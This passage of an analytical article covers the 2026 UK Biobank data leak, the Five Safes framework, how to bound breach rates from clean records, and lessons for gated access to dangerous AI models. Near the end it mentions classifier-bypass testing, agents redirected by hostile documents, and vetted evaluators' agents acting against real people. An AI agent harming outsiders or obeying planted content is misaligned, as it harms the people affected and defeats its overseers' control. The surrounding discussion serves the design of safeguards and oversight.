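For the first listing, staff posed as a buyer and asked for details. The seller sent screenshots, which staff matched to UK Biobank's records and traced to the hospital's project. The screenshot for the second listing showed identifiers that UK Biobank had issued to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital. But when the lead researcher there contacted the seller and examined the dataset on offer, it turned out to come from a different project, led by Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. Nobody has explained how the Beijing identifiers got into the advertisement.

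Some press accounts misreported what happened. Building Better Healthcare's *UK Biobank cyber breach exposes data of 500,000 volunteers for sale online* (2026) reported that the data had been "hacked" and attributed the claim to the technology minister, Ian Murray, but Murray's *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons* (2026) doesn't mention hacking. The Next Web's *UK Biobank’s 500,000 genomes were listed for sale on Alibaba* correctly ruled out a hack but reported that three institutions had listed genomes. The committee found tables of health data and traced two of the listings to individuals who had no right to use the platform. Researchers had never been able to download the whole genome sequences.

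The committee's account also has limits. It relied heavily on what the hospitals told UK Biobank, which could verify little of it. Every member already sat on another UK Biobank committee, and one chaired the committee that reviews access applications. An outside risk expert advised the committee and added a separate commentary.

UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. Murray told MPs that this was also the view of "the vendor", which seems to mean Alibaba. The vendor could have missed a sale, however, because sellers on Xianyu send files through other channels, such as online storage, and could take payment there too. A company working for UK Biobank obtained five datasets linked to the listings, which shows that sellers were able to deliver. Four were public statistics, and the fifth contained participants' records.

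UK Biobank was already paying that company to monitor the internet and the dark web, but none of its controls had detected the listings. The outside expert concluded that without the email, UK Biobank might never have known about them. Another anonymous researcher wrote on 25 April about MUMDATA, a Chinese company that offers training in data analysis. UK Biobank traced a screenshot in the company's training materials to a project at Soochow University, but could not conclusively link the sample dataset it had received to any project.

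### What UK Biobank meant by the Five Safes

Since August 2024, UK Biobank had blocked researchers from downloading the participant records it supplied, with a few exceptions. They could still download their own results, which journals require for publication. According to the committee, UK Biobank believes that in all three cases people altered the records and then exported them. Its policy and training prohibited this, but no person or program checked whether files exported as results contained participants' records.

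UK Biobank nevertheless had an entry under each of the five headings:

| Element | What UK Biobank meant by it | What this left open |
|---|---|---|
| Safe data | Records without names, addresses or other direct identifiers | Whether someone who knows a few facts about a participant could find their record |
| Safe projects | Approved health research in the public interest | What people did with the data after approval |
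| Safe people | Vetted researchers | Who was using a vetted researcher's account |
| Safe settings | A contract with strict security requirements | Whether the institution met them |
| Safe outputs | Review of researchers' publications | Any file that never led to a publication |

In a trusted research environment, "safe outputs" normally means that staff check results before release. A review of publications happens after the results have left the system, and it misses anyone who exports records to sell them. "Safe settings" also gave less protection than the name suggests, because it relied on institutions to protect their own computers as their contracts required.

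UK Biobank explains that these descriptions date from 2012, when today's kind of secure platform was not available. That is a fair defence of the original arrangement, but it is less convincing for the years after 2021, when researchers could still download most of the data even though UK Biobank had opened its own platform to all of them. By 2025 it had also recognised the risk to family doctors' records and agreed with NHS England and the government to keep them off the platform until it could check outgoing files, but it left its other records exposed to the same risk.

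Ritchie advises recording a missing control rather than finding something to put under its heading, which would have helped here. An entry reading "outputs: no check before export" would have shown the board where the platform was relying on trust. The risk itself was known, since UK Biobank had already identified the loss or publication of data as its highest strategic risk.

### Copies that nobody can recall

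The listings drew attention to a much larger number of copies that researchers had obtained legitimately. Between 2012 and mid-2024, UK Biobank provided downloads to more than 4,000 projects. Institutions had to delete the data when their projects ended, but about 700 institutions have not confirmed that they did. Around 1,200 projects with downloaded data were still running in April 2026, and the last are due to end by April 2027. About 200 institutions have exemptions that let them keep working outside the platform.

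An unconfirmed deletion isn't necessarily a breach, because the laboratory may have deleted the files and forgotten to return the form. A signed form also doesn't prove that nobody kept a copy on an old backup. UK Biobank's contract allows it to audit institutions, and the committee recommended that it now do so.

Researchers had also been publishing participants' data by accident. Many journals ask researchers to share their analysis code, and some researchers uploaded participants' records along with their code to GitHub, a public code-sharing site. UK Biobank's *Use of 3rd party code-sharing repositories (e.g. GitHub)* warned them about this in October 2022. The warning evidently wasn't enough, since UK Biobank sent GitHub 80 legal notices between July and December 2025 asking it to remove material, according to The Next Web. One exposed file held hospital diagnoses and dates for more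 than 400,000 participants.

Luc Rocher, a privacy researcher at Oxford, has tracked these notices in *UK Biobank health data keeps ending up on GitHub*, posted under the name Cynddl. By late April 2026, Rocher had counted 110, aimed at 197 code repositories belonging to 170 developers. In the editorial *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, Rocher and Morley (2026) criticised UK Biobank for playing down the exposures. The editorial appeared on 14 April, the day the anonymous email arrived.

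How much harm these copies can do depends on whether someone could recognise a participant in them. The Next Web describes a Guardian test in which a reporter found one volunteer's hospital diagnoses using only their month and year of birth and details of a major operation. UK Biobank replies that it knows of nobody who has been identified without their cooperation. The volunteer had agreed to the test, but a relative or colleague could already know the same facts. Hallam (2026), in *UK*, reports that Murray told MPs the charity could not guarantee that nobody would be identified, though it considered this unlikely in most circumstances.

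All three listings involved Chinese institutions, but Murray also mentioned that Yale had temporarily lost its accreditation over a data breach.

### Closure, regulators and reopening

UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April at the government's request and stopped all running analyses. It told researchers to expect the platform back in early May, but the closure lasted more than six months, and researchers complained about missed thesis deadlines and delayed projects. UK Biobank extended every project by six months to compensate (Collins, 2026, *UKB-RAP*).

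UK Biobank planned to reopen the platform in phases from September. Its *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* listed three conditions: outside experts had to confirm that the platform was secure, the bodies that supply health records had to approve, and each project and institution had to be up to date with training, annual reports and deletions. Researchers would not be able to download any results until the manual output check was ready, and its capacity would be limited.

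The condition about deletions gives institutions a strong reason to deal with their old copies only if they still want access, so it does not motivate a laboratory that finished its only project in 2019 and has moved on to other work.

Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reports that UK Biobank announced on 22 October that an independent security company had cleared the platform. On 13 November UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the health data bodies. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for a users' meeting on 16 December, refers to a "staged reopening", so researchers were probably about to return, or some already had.

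The regulators have been slower, and none of their inquiries appears to have produced a public finding by early December. UK Biobank reported the incident to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, on 17 April, and the ICO confirmed a week later that it was making inquiries (Figueiredo, 2026). The ICO's criminal investigators are separately considering whether somebody outside UK Biobank committed an offence. The Health Research Authority was also investigating in June.

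Most participants stayed in UK Biobank. By 22 May, 158 had confirmed they were withdrawing, about one in 2,700 of those it could contact. The committee found that the main source of dissatisfaction was the delay in telling people, many of whom learned about the breach from the news.

Scientists disagreed about how far UK Biobank should tighten its rules. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, Rocher argued for a system like OpenSAFELY, where researchers send code to the records and never see them. Louise Thomas, who develops methods for analysing medical images, objected that researchers like her have to work with the images directly. She said that training a model on them can take months and isn't feasible on UK Biobank's platform. Both could be right, since a system that works for tables of diagnoses may not work for brain scans.

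### Carelessness, convenience and deliberate misuse

These incidents had different causes, and a control that prevents one type may do nothing about another.

| Type | Example at UK Biobank | How it comes to light | Possible counterpart with a restricted AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Publishing records along with analysis code | Searches of public sites | A security tester leaves an exploit in a public repository |
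| Rule-breaking for convenience | Doing useful health research that nobody approved | Comparing publications with the application | A vetted user lends an account to a busy colleague |
| Deliberate misuse | Exporting records to sell them | A tip-off | Someone uses a vetted account to prepare an attack |

One incident can involve more than one type. The committee doesn't say how the postgraduate and the temporary employee obtained the accounts they used. If the registered researchers lent them the accounts to save time, that shortcut made both deliberate thefts possible. If the two took the passwords without permission, better training for the account holders might have made little difference.

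Thefts are probably harder to detect than careless exposures, because a thief tries not to be noticed, while a careless person leaves the file in public under their own account. Among the known cases, carelessness is far more common. The notices to GitHub named 170 developers, and only three listings seemed to offer participants' records, a ratio of 57 to 1. But if UK Biobank finds 80% of careless exposures and 5% of thefts, the true numbers are about 213 and 60, a ratio of less than 4 to 1. These detection rates are invented, though no one has better figures, and some notices may have concerned files without participants' records.

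Services with stricter environments can record mistakes as rejections instead of leaks. When an OpenSAFELY researcher forgets to remove a small count, a checker rejects the file. About half of OpenSAFELY's rejected requests contained counts that were small or unrounded. UK Biobank had no checkers, so it learned of comparable mistakes only after they were public. A high number of rejections can therefore be a sign that the controls are working.

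Strict services also close off the easier ways of taking data. Someone who borrowed an OpenSAFELY account would see only summary results that two people had approved. In the secure facilities of national statistical offices, where researchers see individual records, a thief would have to get a file past the output check, photograph the screen or memorise its contents. Photographing and memorising leave no trace in the system's logs. A statistical office that knows of no thefts has probably had fewer than a service with open downloads, but any it has had would be harder to detect.

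Audits can find breaches that an institution would never report. NHS England audits organisations that receive its patient data, and UK Biobank could do the same with the 700 institutions that have not confirmed deletion. UK Biobank's committee proposed "risk-based" audits, which would start with the institutions that seem most likely to have a problem. This is the quickest way to find leftover copies, but the results would be misleading about the other institutions. If UK Biobank also audited a small random sample, it could estimate how many institutions still hold data.

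### Breaches of gated AI access

AI developers have had similar failures with models they meant to share only with selected users. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA language model to researchers whose applications it had approved. Within about a week, somebody had posted them online for anyone to download. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked one of its older models. In November 2024 a group of artists who were testing Sora, OpenAI's video generator, opened it to the public in protest at how the company treated them.

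The first two cases resemble UK Biobank's old downloads, because the recipients held copies that the custodian could not take back. Sora ran on OpenAI's servers, so the company was able to stop the unauthorised use within hours by suspending access. None of these models would have helped much with a serious cyberattack or with making a pathogen, so the leaks did limited harm. The people responsible may have taken the rules less seriously for the same reason, so the cases are an uncertain guide to how users of a dangerous model would behave.

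The borrowed account is the closest parallel for current programmes in cyber security and biology. Checking for logins from unusual locations might not have revealed the two borrowers at UK Biobank, because both apparently worked at the same institution as the account holder. An AI developer has the advantage that it can read users' requests. A reviewer may notice if a bank's tester suddenly starts asking about hospital equipment, whereas an analysis of heart disease looks much the same whoever runs it.

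AI developers are less able than data services to trace misuse to a user. UK Biobank could trace a screenshot to a single project because the image contained identifiers issued to that project. An exploit written with a model's help usually contains no such identifier, so a developer might see the damage in the news without connecting it to one of its own users. A developer that knows of no misuse therefore has weaker evidence that none has occurred than a data service in the same position.

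### What a clean record can prove

The number of breaches a custodian observes is, on average, the true number multiplied by the chance of detecting each one:

observed breaches = true breaches × chance of detection

If UK Biobank detected one theft in ten, three known thefts would suggest about 30 in total. Even that estimate would be unreliable, because all three discoveries depended on one email from an anonymous researcher, which reported the first listing and prompted the search that found the other two. Without that email, UK Biobank might not have known about any of the three thefts.

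A custodian can sometimes estimate its chance of detecting a breach by comparing two independent searches. Suppose UK Biobank's staff found 60 exposed files on public sites, an outside researcher found 40, and 30 files appeared on both lists. The staff would have found 30 of the researcher's 40 files, or 75%. If their 60 files were also about 75% of the total, there would be 80 files, including ten that neither search found. The method underestimates the total when both searches tend to find the same easy cases, and it can't count files that nobody could find by searching.

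When a custodian has observed no breaches, the rule of three gives an approximate upper bound on the true breach rate. Suppose each of *n* independent trials has the same probability *p* of a breach. The chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. When *n* is large, this bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

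Suppose a data service has had 1,000 researchers a year for ten years and no breaches. That makes 10,000 researcher-years, so the upper bound on the breach rate is 3 in 10,000 per researcher per year. At that rate, the service would average about one breach every three years, but would still have a 5% chance of going ten years without one.

This assumes that the service would have noticed every breach, but a service that misses most breaches can go a long time without recording one. If the service notices only one in five, the upper bound is five times as high, at 15 in 10,000, or up to 15 breaches over the decade. In general, the bound is 3/(*n* × *d*), where *d* is the chance of detecting a breach.

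The rule of three also applies to UK Biobank, which knows of no cases in 14 years of outsiders identifying any of its 500,000 participants without their cooperation. Even with perfect detection, that record would give an upper bound of 3 in 500,000, or about 1 in 167,000, but UK Biobank's report wrongly puts the rate at less than 1 in 500,000. Detection is also likely to be poor, since someone who finds a neighbour's psychiatric history in the data has good reason to keep quiet about it.

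More importantly, the calculation uses the number of participants when it should use the number of attempts to identify them. If nobody has tried, the clean record doesn't show how hard it would be. The Guardian's reporter tried with one willing volunteer and succeeded. The committee itself complained that research on this risk lacks hard evidence and "probabilistic rigour", and it recommended an outside study.

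Random audits would put the rule to better use. If UK Biobank audited 60 of the 700 institutions at random and found no leftover data, the upper bound would be 3/60, or 5%, about 35 institutions. UK Biobank could then decide whether that risk justified more audits. The auditors would still have to be good at finding hidden copies.

The assumption that breaches are independent is often the weakest. Researchers in one laboratory learn habits from each other, and a student who discovers how to get records past a download block can tell friends. Breaches then come in clusters, so ten years without one provide less reassurance than the formula suggests. The rule also applies only while conditions stay the same. UK Biobank's experience before 2016, when researchers received narrow datasets, would have been a poor guide to the later years when they could get almost everything.

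### When one breach could cause mass harm

A breach rate that is acceptable for a data service can be far too high for a dangerous AI capability. Assuming perfect detection, the service with a clean record over 10,000 researcher-years has an upper bound of 3 breaches per 10,000 researcher-years. At that rate, a developer with 5,000 vetted users could expect 1.5 breaches a year, with about a 78% chance of at least one. The true rate could be much lower, or even zero, but the record can't rule out a rate this high.

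Most breaches wouldn't lead to a catastrophe. If a vetted tester lends an account to a colleague, the colleague probably wants help with ordinary work. If one breach in 1,000 gave access to somebody willing and able to cause mass harm with it, a 78% yearly chance of at least one breach would mean about a 0.15% yearly chance of one that dangerous, or about 3% over 20 years. Whether that is tolerable depends on the harm. Few people would accept a 3% chance of an engineered pandemic in return for more convenient access to a model, but some might accept the same chance of a costly cyberattack if access also prevented several other attacks.

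The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, and breach records from data services can't provide a real one. Most people who misuse health records want money, a publication or less paperwork. Someone who wants to start an epidemic would have little interest in UK Biobank's tables but might try hard to borrow a virologist's account on a restricted biological model. Dangerous people could therefore make up a much larger share of rule-breakers there than at a data service.

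A developer can't wait for better evidence from its own users, because the model would be obsolete long before there was enough. To rule out a 1% yearly chance of a breach among 5,000 users, the developer would need 1.5 million user-years without a breach, which would take 300 years. If it noticed only one breach in five, it would need 1,500 years.

A developer can learn more quickly from staged breaches. Suppose it arranged for 40 vetted users to lend their accounts to colleagues without telling its monitoring team, and the team noticed ten of the loans. The developer would learn that it detects roughly a quarter of loans, and that its count of known account sharing is too low by a factor of about four. UK Biobank could have run a similar test on its platform with invented records and discovered the missing output check without losing any real records.

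Tests in which outsiders are paid to attack a system have an even higher chance of detection, because the attackers want to report their successes. In tests of Anthropic's newest classifiers, attackers found one serious bypass in about 198,000 attempts. With one observed event, the upper bound on the bypass rate is about 4.7/*n*, or roughly one in 42,000 attempts. The real uncertainty is larger because the attempts were not independent, since attackers refine what worked before. These tests also measure only how well a control resists people trying to beat it, not how many of a developer's vetted users would try.

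## Limits of the framework with generative systems

Audits and staged attacks can show whether a control works if the custodian knows what the control should stop. That is harder to specify for generative systems, which produce new text, code or images. Green and Ritchie limit their account of the Five Safes to research uses such as statistical analysis, because they think operational uses, including AI modelling, raise different challenges. Four of those challenges matter here: harmless answers can combine into something harmful, a trained model can carry records out of a secure system, someone can train one model on another's answers, and one vetted person can run hundreds of agents.

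### Harmless answers that add up

Suppose a clinic with 20 staff publishes its total pay, £800,000. A researcher later publishes the total for the 19 who work full-time, £710,000. Both totals cover more than ten people, and nobody's pay dominates either. But anyone who knows that the clinic has a single part-time consultant can subtract the second total from the first and learn that the consultant earns £90,000.

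A data service can test for this kind of differencing because each total is an equation. If *x*₁ to *x*₂₀ are the salaries, the two releases are:

- *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*₁₉ + *x*₂₀ = 800,000
- *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*₁₉ = 710,000

A salary is exposed if someone can add, subtract or multiply the equations until only that salary is left. A computer can check this for everyone in the file before each new release. The check will miss totals that other organisations have published, but it can cover everything the service itself has released.

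Differential privacy goes further by limiting what all the releases can reveal together. The service adds random noise to each result, so that including or omitting any one person's data changes the probability of any given result by a factor of at most *e*^ε. A smaller ε means more noise and better protection. The values add up across releases, so ten results at 0.1 each have a combined ε of at most 1, and the service can stop releasing results when the total reaches a set limit. Green and Ritchie cite Bailie, who suggests choosing the amount of noise in light of the other four controls. A secure facility with trained users could presumably use less noise.

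Both methods work because the service knows which values it is protecting and how results combine. An AI developer knows neither. It can list some things it never wants to supply, such as a protocol for making a particular pathogen, but it can't list every set of ordinary answers that would bring someone closer to making it. Which sets would do this depends, like uplift, on the user and the alternatives available. Answers also don't add up the way salaries do, since nine steps of a ten-step procedure may be enough for an expert but useless to a beginner.

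Checking every combination of a user's requests would be impractical. Just 1,000 requests form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three, nearly all of them harmless.

The best reply is that a developer can look for suspicious patterns in a user's history instead of identifying the harmful combination. Suppose one vetted user in 5,000 is preparing an attack and is three times as likely as an honest user to send a certain type of request. One such request raises the probability that a user is preparing an attack to only about 1 in 1,700. Ten raise it to 92%, because they multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

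However, that calculation treats each request as independent evidence. An honest virologist starting a new experiment might send all ten in an afternoon for the same innocent reason. If the ten requests count as only three independent ones, the probability is about 0.5%. A suspicious history therefore justifies asking the user a question, but seldom closing the account.

A user's request history is much easier to interpret when the user has an approved project, because the developer can ask about requests that fall outside the permitted tasks. Most vetted users of cyber models have no list of permitted tasks. If a user divides the work among several companies' models, each company also has only part of the history.

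### Trained models as outputs

Researchers in a trusted research environment sometimes want to take out a model they have trained on its records. The model's weights are millions of numbers that nobody can read the way they would read a table. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021), which draws on interviews with 14 British and six foreign environments, warns that a model isn't safe merely because a checker can't see anything disclosive in it.

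One danger is memorisation, in which a model retains details of a particular record and can reproduce them. Memorisation is easy to confuse with generalisation. For example, a model that predicts insulin for a patient with diabetes may only have learned what doctors usually prescribe.

Another danger is membership inference, which means telling whether a person's record was in the training data. If all the records came from a clinic for a stigmatised illness, knowing that someone was in the data reveals the illness. *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker also needs a check like this to tell real records from plausible inventions, because models can produce both.

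A British project called GRAIMATTER made the first detailed study of how environments should handle these risks. Its technical report, Jefferson, Liley and colleagues' *GRAIMATTER Green Paper* (2022), on which Ritchie was a co-author, concluded that environments had no mature processes for dealing with them. Some banned machine learning because they didn't know how to check it. The project considered researchers who include personal data in a model by mistake, researchers who hide it there on purpose, and outsiders who attack a model after its release. The public summary, GRAIMATTER's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), describes several measures:

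- **Simulated attacks.** Before release, staff try to extract information from the model. They use records kept out of the training data for comparison.
- **Safer training.** Researchers can use differential privacy or "safe wrappers", which are instructions added to their code to make the resulting model less risky. Staff still have to run the attacks, because neither method guarantees safety.
- **Queries instead of release.** The environment can keep the model and let outsiders send it questions. It can then watch for suspicious activity, such as many requests with nearly identical data.
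- **Earlier approval of later uses.** An ethics committee should ask who else might receive the model, since a health board might share it with others.

GRAIMATTER didn't set a general pass mark, because the safe threshold depends on the data and the type of model. Staff need several tests and an expert to interpret them, so checking a model takes more work than checking a table. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) presents SACRO-ML, a set of tools that automates the attacks and can identify some risky models before researchers use computing time to train them. Even so, a later paper, *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, calls this checking "very much a specialist activity".

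A service without such specialists can refuse. UK LLC, which runs a research environment for data from long-term population studies, said in May 2026 that no AI model may enter or leave it. It expects to relax at least the ban on bringing models in as the risks become clearer.

### How much models memorise

Recent evidence suggests that the risk depends heavily on how researchers train the model. In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on the records of 228,508 American hospital patients to predict the next event in a patient's history. They compared its performance on those patients and on patients it had never encountered. If it did better on the first group, it had probably memorised something.

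In one test, the researchers gave the model just enough of a patient's history to distinguish that patient from everyone else in the training data, and counted how often it then produced a diagnosis of depression. In another, they trained a second model on records with a random label added, A or B. The label had no medical meaning, so a model could recover it only by memorising it. They scored recovery of the label on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

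| Test | Patients in the training data | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Depression produced, patients with the diagnosis | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| Depression produced, patients without it | 11.0% | 12.0% |
| Random label recovered | 0.549 | 0.500 |
| Random label recovered, model trained on only 1,000 patients | 1.000 | 0.500 |

The model had learned how common depression is and which patients are somewhat more likely to have it, but the test found no sign that it had retained individual diagnoses. A third test, in which the model had to reconstruct part of a patient's history, found a gap of at most 0.7 percentage points between the two groups. The labels show that the model memorised a little. The last row comes from a model that the researchers deliberately trained too long on too few people, and that model had memorised nearly everything.

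These results are reassuring about one small, carefully trained model, which was not leaving a trusted research environment. They don't rule out serious leaks about a few unusual patients, which an average can hide. They show that staff at such an environment could learn a lot by running this kind of test before releasing a model, but they would have to plan the label test in advance because it requires a separately trained model.

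UK Biobank's Oversight Committee was more worried. In June 2026 it saw "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce them. It asked for a faster review of the risk but gave no figures. Its concern is compatible with Stibbe and colleagues' results, since their overfitted model shows what can happen when training goes wrong.

UK Biobank's rule on sharing models is the weaker part of its position. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* allows researchers to give a trained model to others unless the model could retrieve participants' records, generate equivalent data or otherwise substitute for access to the records. The researchers themselves must judge whether it could. They have an interest in concluding that it couldn't, and GRAIMATTER's experience suggests that many lack the expertise to find out. But researchers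 must also return the model's weights to UK Biobank, which could therefore run the attacks itself before anyone shares the model. An airlock that only searches files for tables of participants would not find records memorised in the weights.

Privacy law gives custodians little guidance on how much testing is enough. Tonekaboni and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act sets no threshold for memorisation or membership inference. They suggest judging a leak by what an attacker must already know and what they would learn. In one of their hypothetical cases, a user asks for a typical brain scan and gets a near-copy of a real patient's scan. The user needs no prior knowledge of the patient, but learns little unless something else links the scan to a name.

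### The Foresight dispute

Foresight is a much larger test of whether the public will accept such models. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it inside NHS England's secure environment on records from about 57 million people in England. It predicts the next event in a patient's history much as a chatbot predicts the next word. *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, from the NIHR Biomedical Research Centre at UCLH, presented it as a way to find patients whom early treatment might save.

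Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reported in June 2025 that the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners hadn't known about the project, Foresight. Family doctors had supplied some of its data for Covid-19 research. The two bodies asked NHS England to stop the processing and refer itself to the ICO, the data protection regulator. NHS England defended its controls but paused the project while its data protection officer investigated. More than a year later, NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* still described it as paused.

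The campaign group medConfidential (2025) complained to the ICO that the project had skipped the review that projects using family doctors' data should receive. The group later wrote in *The Adolescent Health Study* that the ICO had found that the project hadn't followed NHS England's rules, but had accepted that the project was for Covid purposes and that NHS England was legally responsible for the data. medConfidential is a fierce critic of the organisations involved, and the ICO's report doesn't appear to be public.

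Foresight provides no evidence that models leak patients' records. According to the researchers' August 2026 paper, which medConfidential quotes, they had trained several versions but hadn't yet asked to export even summary results when their access stopped. The dispute is about the project's purpose. The secure setting was still useful, because NHS England could halt the work while the model was on NHS England's system. If the researchers had trained Foresight on downloaded records, NHS England would have had to rely on them to stop.

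medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) proposes that researchers test their models inside the environment and take out only what they learn, such as which patients benefit most from a drug. A checker can read a finding like that, and other scientists can challenge it. The proposal suits research that aims to produce knowledge, but it would not suit a hospital that wants predictions for individual patients, because no short list of findings can replace the model. GRAIMATTER's query service is a better compromise for the hospital, which could send in a patient's history and get a prediction while the weights stayed where they were.

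### Learning from another model's answers

Commercial AI developers already run query services. Customers of a closed model can't download its weights, but they can send it a large number of questions, save its answers, and train another model to reproduce them, a technique called distillation.

The second model usually acquires only part of the first one's ability. It learns little about subjects that nobody asked the first model about, and it may be too small to reproduce the most difficult reasoning. But it can apply what it learns beyond the saved answers. For example, enough worked solutions to programming problems can make it better at solving new ones.

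The limits of blocking requests matter most in cyber security, where a developer can block every request for an exploit and still help a competitor train a model with much of the underlying skill by answering ordinary programming questions. Blocking probably works better for specialised biological knowledge, which rarely appears in answers about other subjects.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026). Developers everywhere do use it, and it isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid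 customers to use it to build competing models.

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Stricter control of answers could lengthen the few months that defenders currently have before an open-weight model catches up, but it would gain them less time if distillation is only one of several factors. Both sides have an interest in their own version, and outsiders can't easily tell how much a model learned from a competitor's answers and how much its developers achieved themselves.

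The Five Safes covers this problem, since Green and Ritchie's questions about outputs include whether data that a user will pass on are suitable for their next use. UK Biobank applies the same idea when it forbids trained models that could substitute for its records. A developer's ban on building competitors is similar, but the developer has far more customers to monitor than UK Biobank does and may not know their real identities.

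A developer has one advantage over UK Biobank, because a thief can take a whole table in one export but distillation normally takes a great many answers. Suppose a copier needs a million answers and the developer allows each account 200 a day. One account would take almost 14 years, but 500 accounts would take ten days. The effectiveness of a volume limit therefore depends on how well the developer can recognise accounts that belong to the same customer. Gated access helps because 500 false security firms are much harder to create than 500 false email addresses.

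### One approved person, many agents

Vetted users can also legitimately produce a large volume of requests, because one person can run hundreds of agents at once. The custodian has approved the person, but the agents make most of the minute-to-minute decisions. An agent works through a login that the custodian gave to someone else, as did the two people who borrowed accounts at UK Biobank.

Whether agents belong under people, settings or outputs is still disputed, but a custodian can compare them with a "safe person" on the same four qualities:

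| Quality | The vetted person | An agent working for that person |
|---|---|---|
| Identified | Documents and a security key | A separate login for each agent, linked to the person |
| Competent | Qualifications and experience | Tests of the model on similar tasks |
| Well-intentioned | Hard to establish | Hard to establish, and a hostile document or website may redirect the agent |
| Accountable | Contract, law and reputation | None, so the person or employer must answer for it |

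An agent can't sign a declaration or lose a career, so the safe person has to be a human. But the custodian shouldn't assume that a safe person's agents are also safe. AISI's trusted evaluators intended no harm to outsiders, but some of their agents still acted against real people.

Holding the account owner responsible, as OpenAI's terms do, establishes who is liable if something goes wrong, but it doesn't ensure that anyone supervises the agents. If one tester runs 200 agents and each takes 300 actions a day, the tester has 60,000 actions to review in a 7.5-hour day, or less than half a second for each. A conscientious tester could accept responsibility for the whole project and still know almost nothing about what the agents did.

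A custodian can at least make sure somebody has considered the agents before it approves a project. UK LLC requires applicants to explain how they will use an AI model and keep the analysis within its approved scope. Researchers who want to add AI to an existing project need fresh ethical approval and ultimately a new application. A full application each time would be too slow for a security team under attack, but a developer could treat a move from one agent to 200 as a change to the project, and ask who will watch the agents, which systems they can reach and who can stop them. If one agent starts another, the same limits should apply to both.

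Limits on volume help most against accidents. Suppose each job given to an agent has one chance in 100,000 of leading to a serious unauthorised action. If a person runs 200 jobs a day for 250 working days a year, the chance of at least one such action in those 50,000 jobs is about 39%. A limit of 20 jobs a day would reduce it to about 5%. These figures are invented and assume that failures are independent. Copies of one model share faults, so failures may instead come in clusters, which makes it especially valuable to have a quick way to stop all the agents at once.

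Such limits do much less against deliberate misuse, because an attacker may need only one working exploit. They can even favour the attacker, since a defender has to search all of an organisation's software for flaws. A developer should therefore count each type of action separately. For example, it could let a bank's agents read the bank's own code without limit, but restrict how many exploits they build and require a person to approve each contact with an outside system. If each approval took a minute, one tester could handle at most 450 in a working day, and the developer could set the daily limit on contacts below that.

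## Whether the five controls work together

Limits on an agent's actions will sometimes fail, and the custodian then needs another control to prevent the harm. Under the Five Safes, a custodian can also accept a weak control from the start, as trusted research environments do when they hold very detailed records. This works only if the strong controls still hold when the weak one fails.

### The house of cards

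In *Not fit for Purpose*, Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts (2020) argue that the five controls often don't work together. They were writing while Australia's federal government was drafting a law based on the framework. They think the framework is more like a house of cards than a graphic equaliser, because the failure of one control can bring down some or all of the others.

Their example is a person whom the custodian hasn't vetted thoroughly. They argue that a stricter setting doesn't make up for this, because the most secure research rooms admit only thoroughly vetted people, and a remote system relies on users choosing not to copy records off the screen. Stricter project approval relies on the applicant's own description of the project. Removing more detail from the records makes them less useful, and the added protection is hard to measure. Stricter output rules fail if users apply the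 rules themselves.

The example is persuasive for controls that rely on the user's honesty, but some controls work regardless of the user's intentions. Anyone can download ONS's public census file, including people who would fail any vetting, which is acceptable because ONS removed the detail first. A staffed airlock can also stop a dishonest researcher from removing files. Culnane and colleagues accept that a secure facility can protect data much better, but object that checking results is expensive and impossible to scale up.

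Controls can also strengthen each other. In another of their examples, the custodian's regular audits of searches improve the setting and also make people safer, because someone tempted to look up a neighbour is less likely to try.

Culnane and colleagues also complain that custodians assess risk at a single moment, although risk changes over time. Cryptographers, by contrast, rate a key as secure until a certain date against an attacker of a certain strength. The criticism applies even more to AI, where a competitor's open-weight model can make an access decision out of date within months.

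### What the defenders reply

Green and Ritchie call the paper a straw man. They argue that it treats "safe" as an absolute standard, which nobody claimed it was, and then shows that no absolute standard is possible. This criticism is only partly fair, because Culnane and colleagues themselves say that safety is a matter of degree. They complain that the word "safe" misleads people, and the British organisation that calls itself "Five Safes compliant" is some evidence that it does.

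The reply also leaves the house of cards standing, because on dependence the two sides agree. Green and Ritchie write that independent is "one of the few things the Five Safes are very definitely not". Ritchie and Green, in *Frameworks, principles and accreditation in modern data management*, had made the same point in June 2020, months before the criticism appeared. If controls on people and settings were independent, a custodian could write:

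safe use = *f*(people, setting)

They argue that the correct form is:

safe use = *f*(people | setting, setting | people)

The vertical bar means "given", so the strength of each control depends on the other.

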